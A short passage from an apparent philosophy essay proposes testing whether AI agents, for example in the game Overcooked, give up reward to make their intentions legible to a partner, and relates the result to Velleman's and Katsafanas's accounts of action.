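A more relevant experiment would test whether agents give anything up to be understood when they get no reward for it. In Overcooked, for instance, an agent might take a slower route through the kitchen because its partner could more easily see where it was going. If language models did this, it would be some evidence that they had an aim like the one Velleman describes, although they might have picked up the habit from human writing. If they didn't, Velleman could say that they weren't really acting. Neither result would settle whether having the aim is part of what makes something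 an action, as Katsafanas's definition requires.
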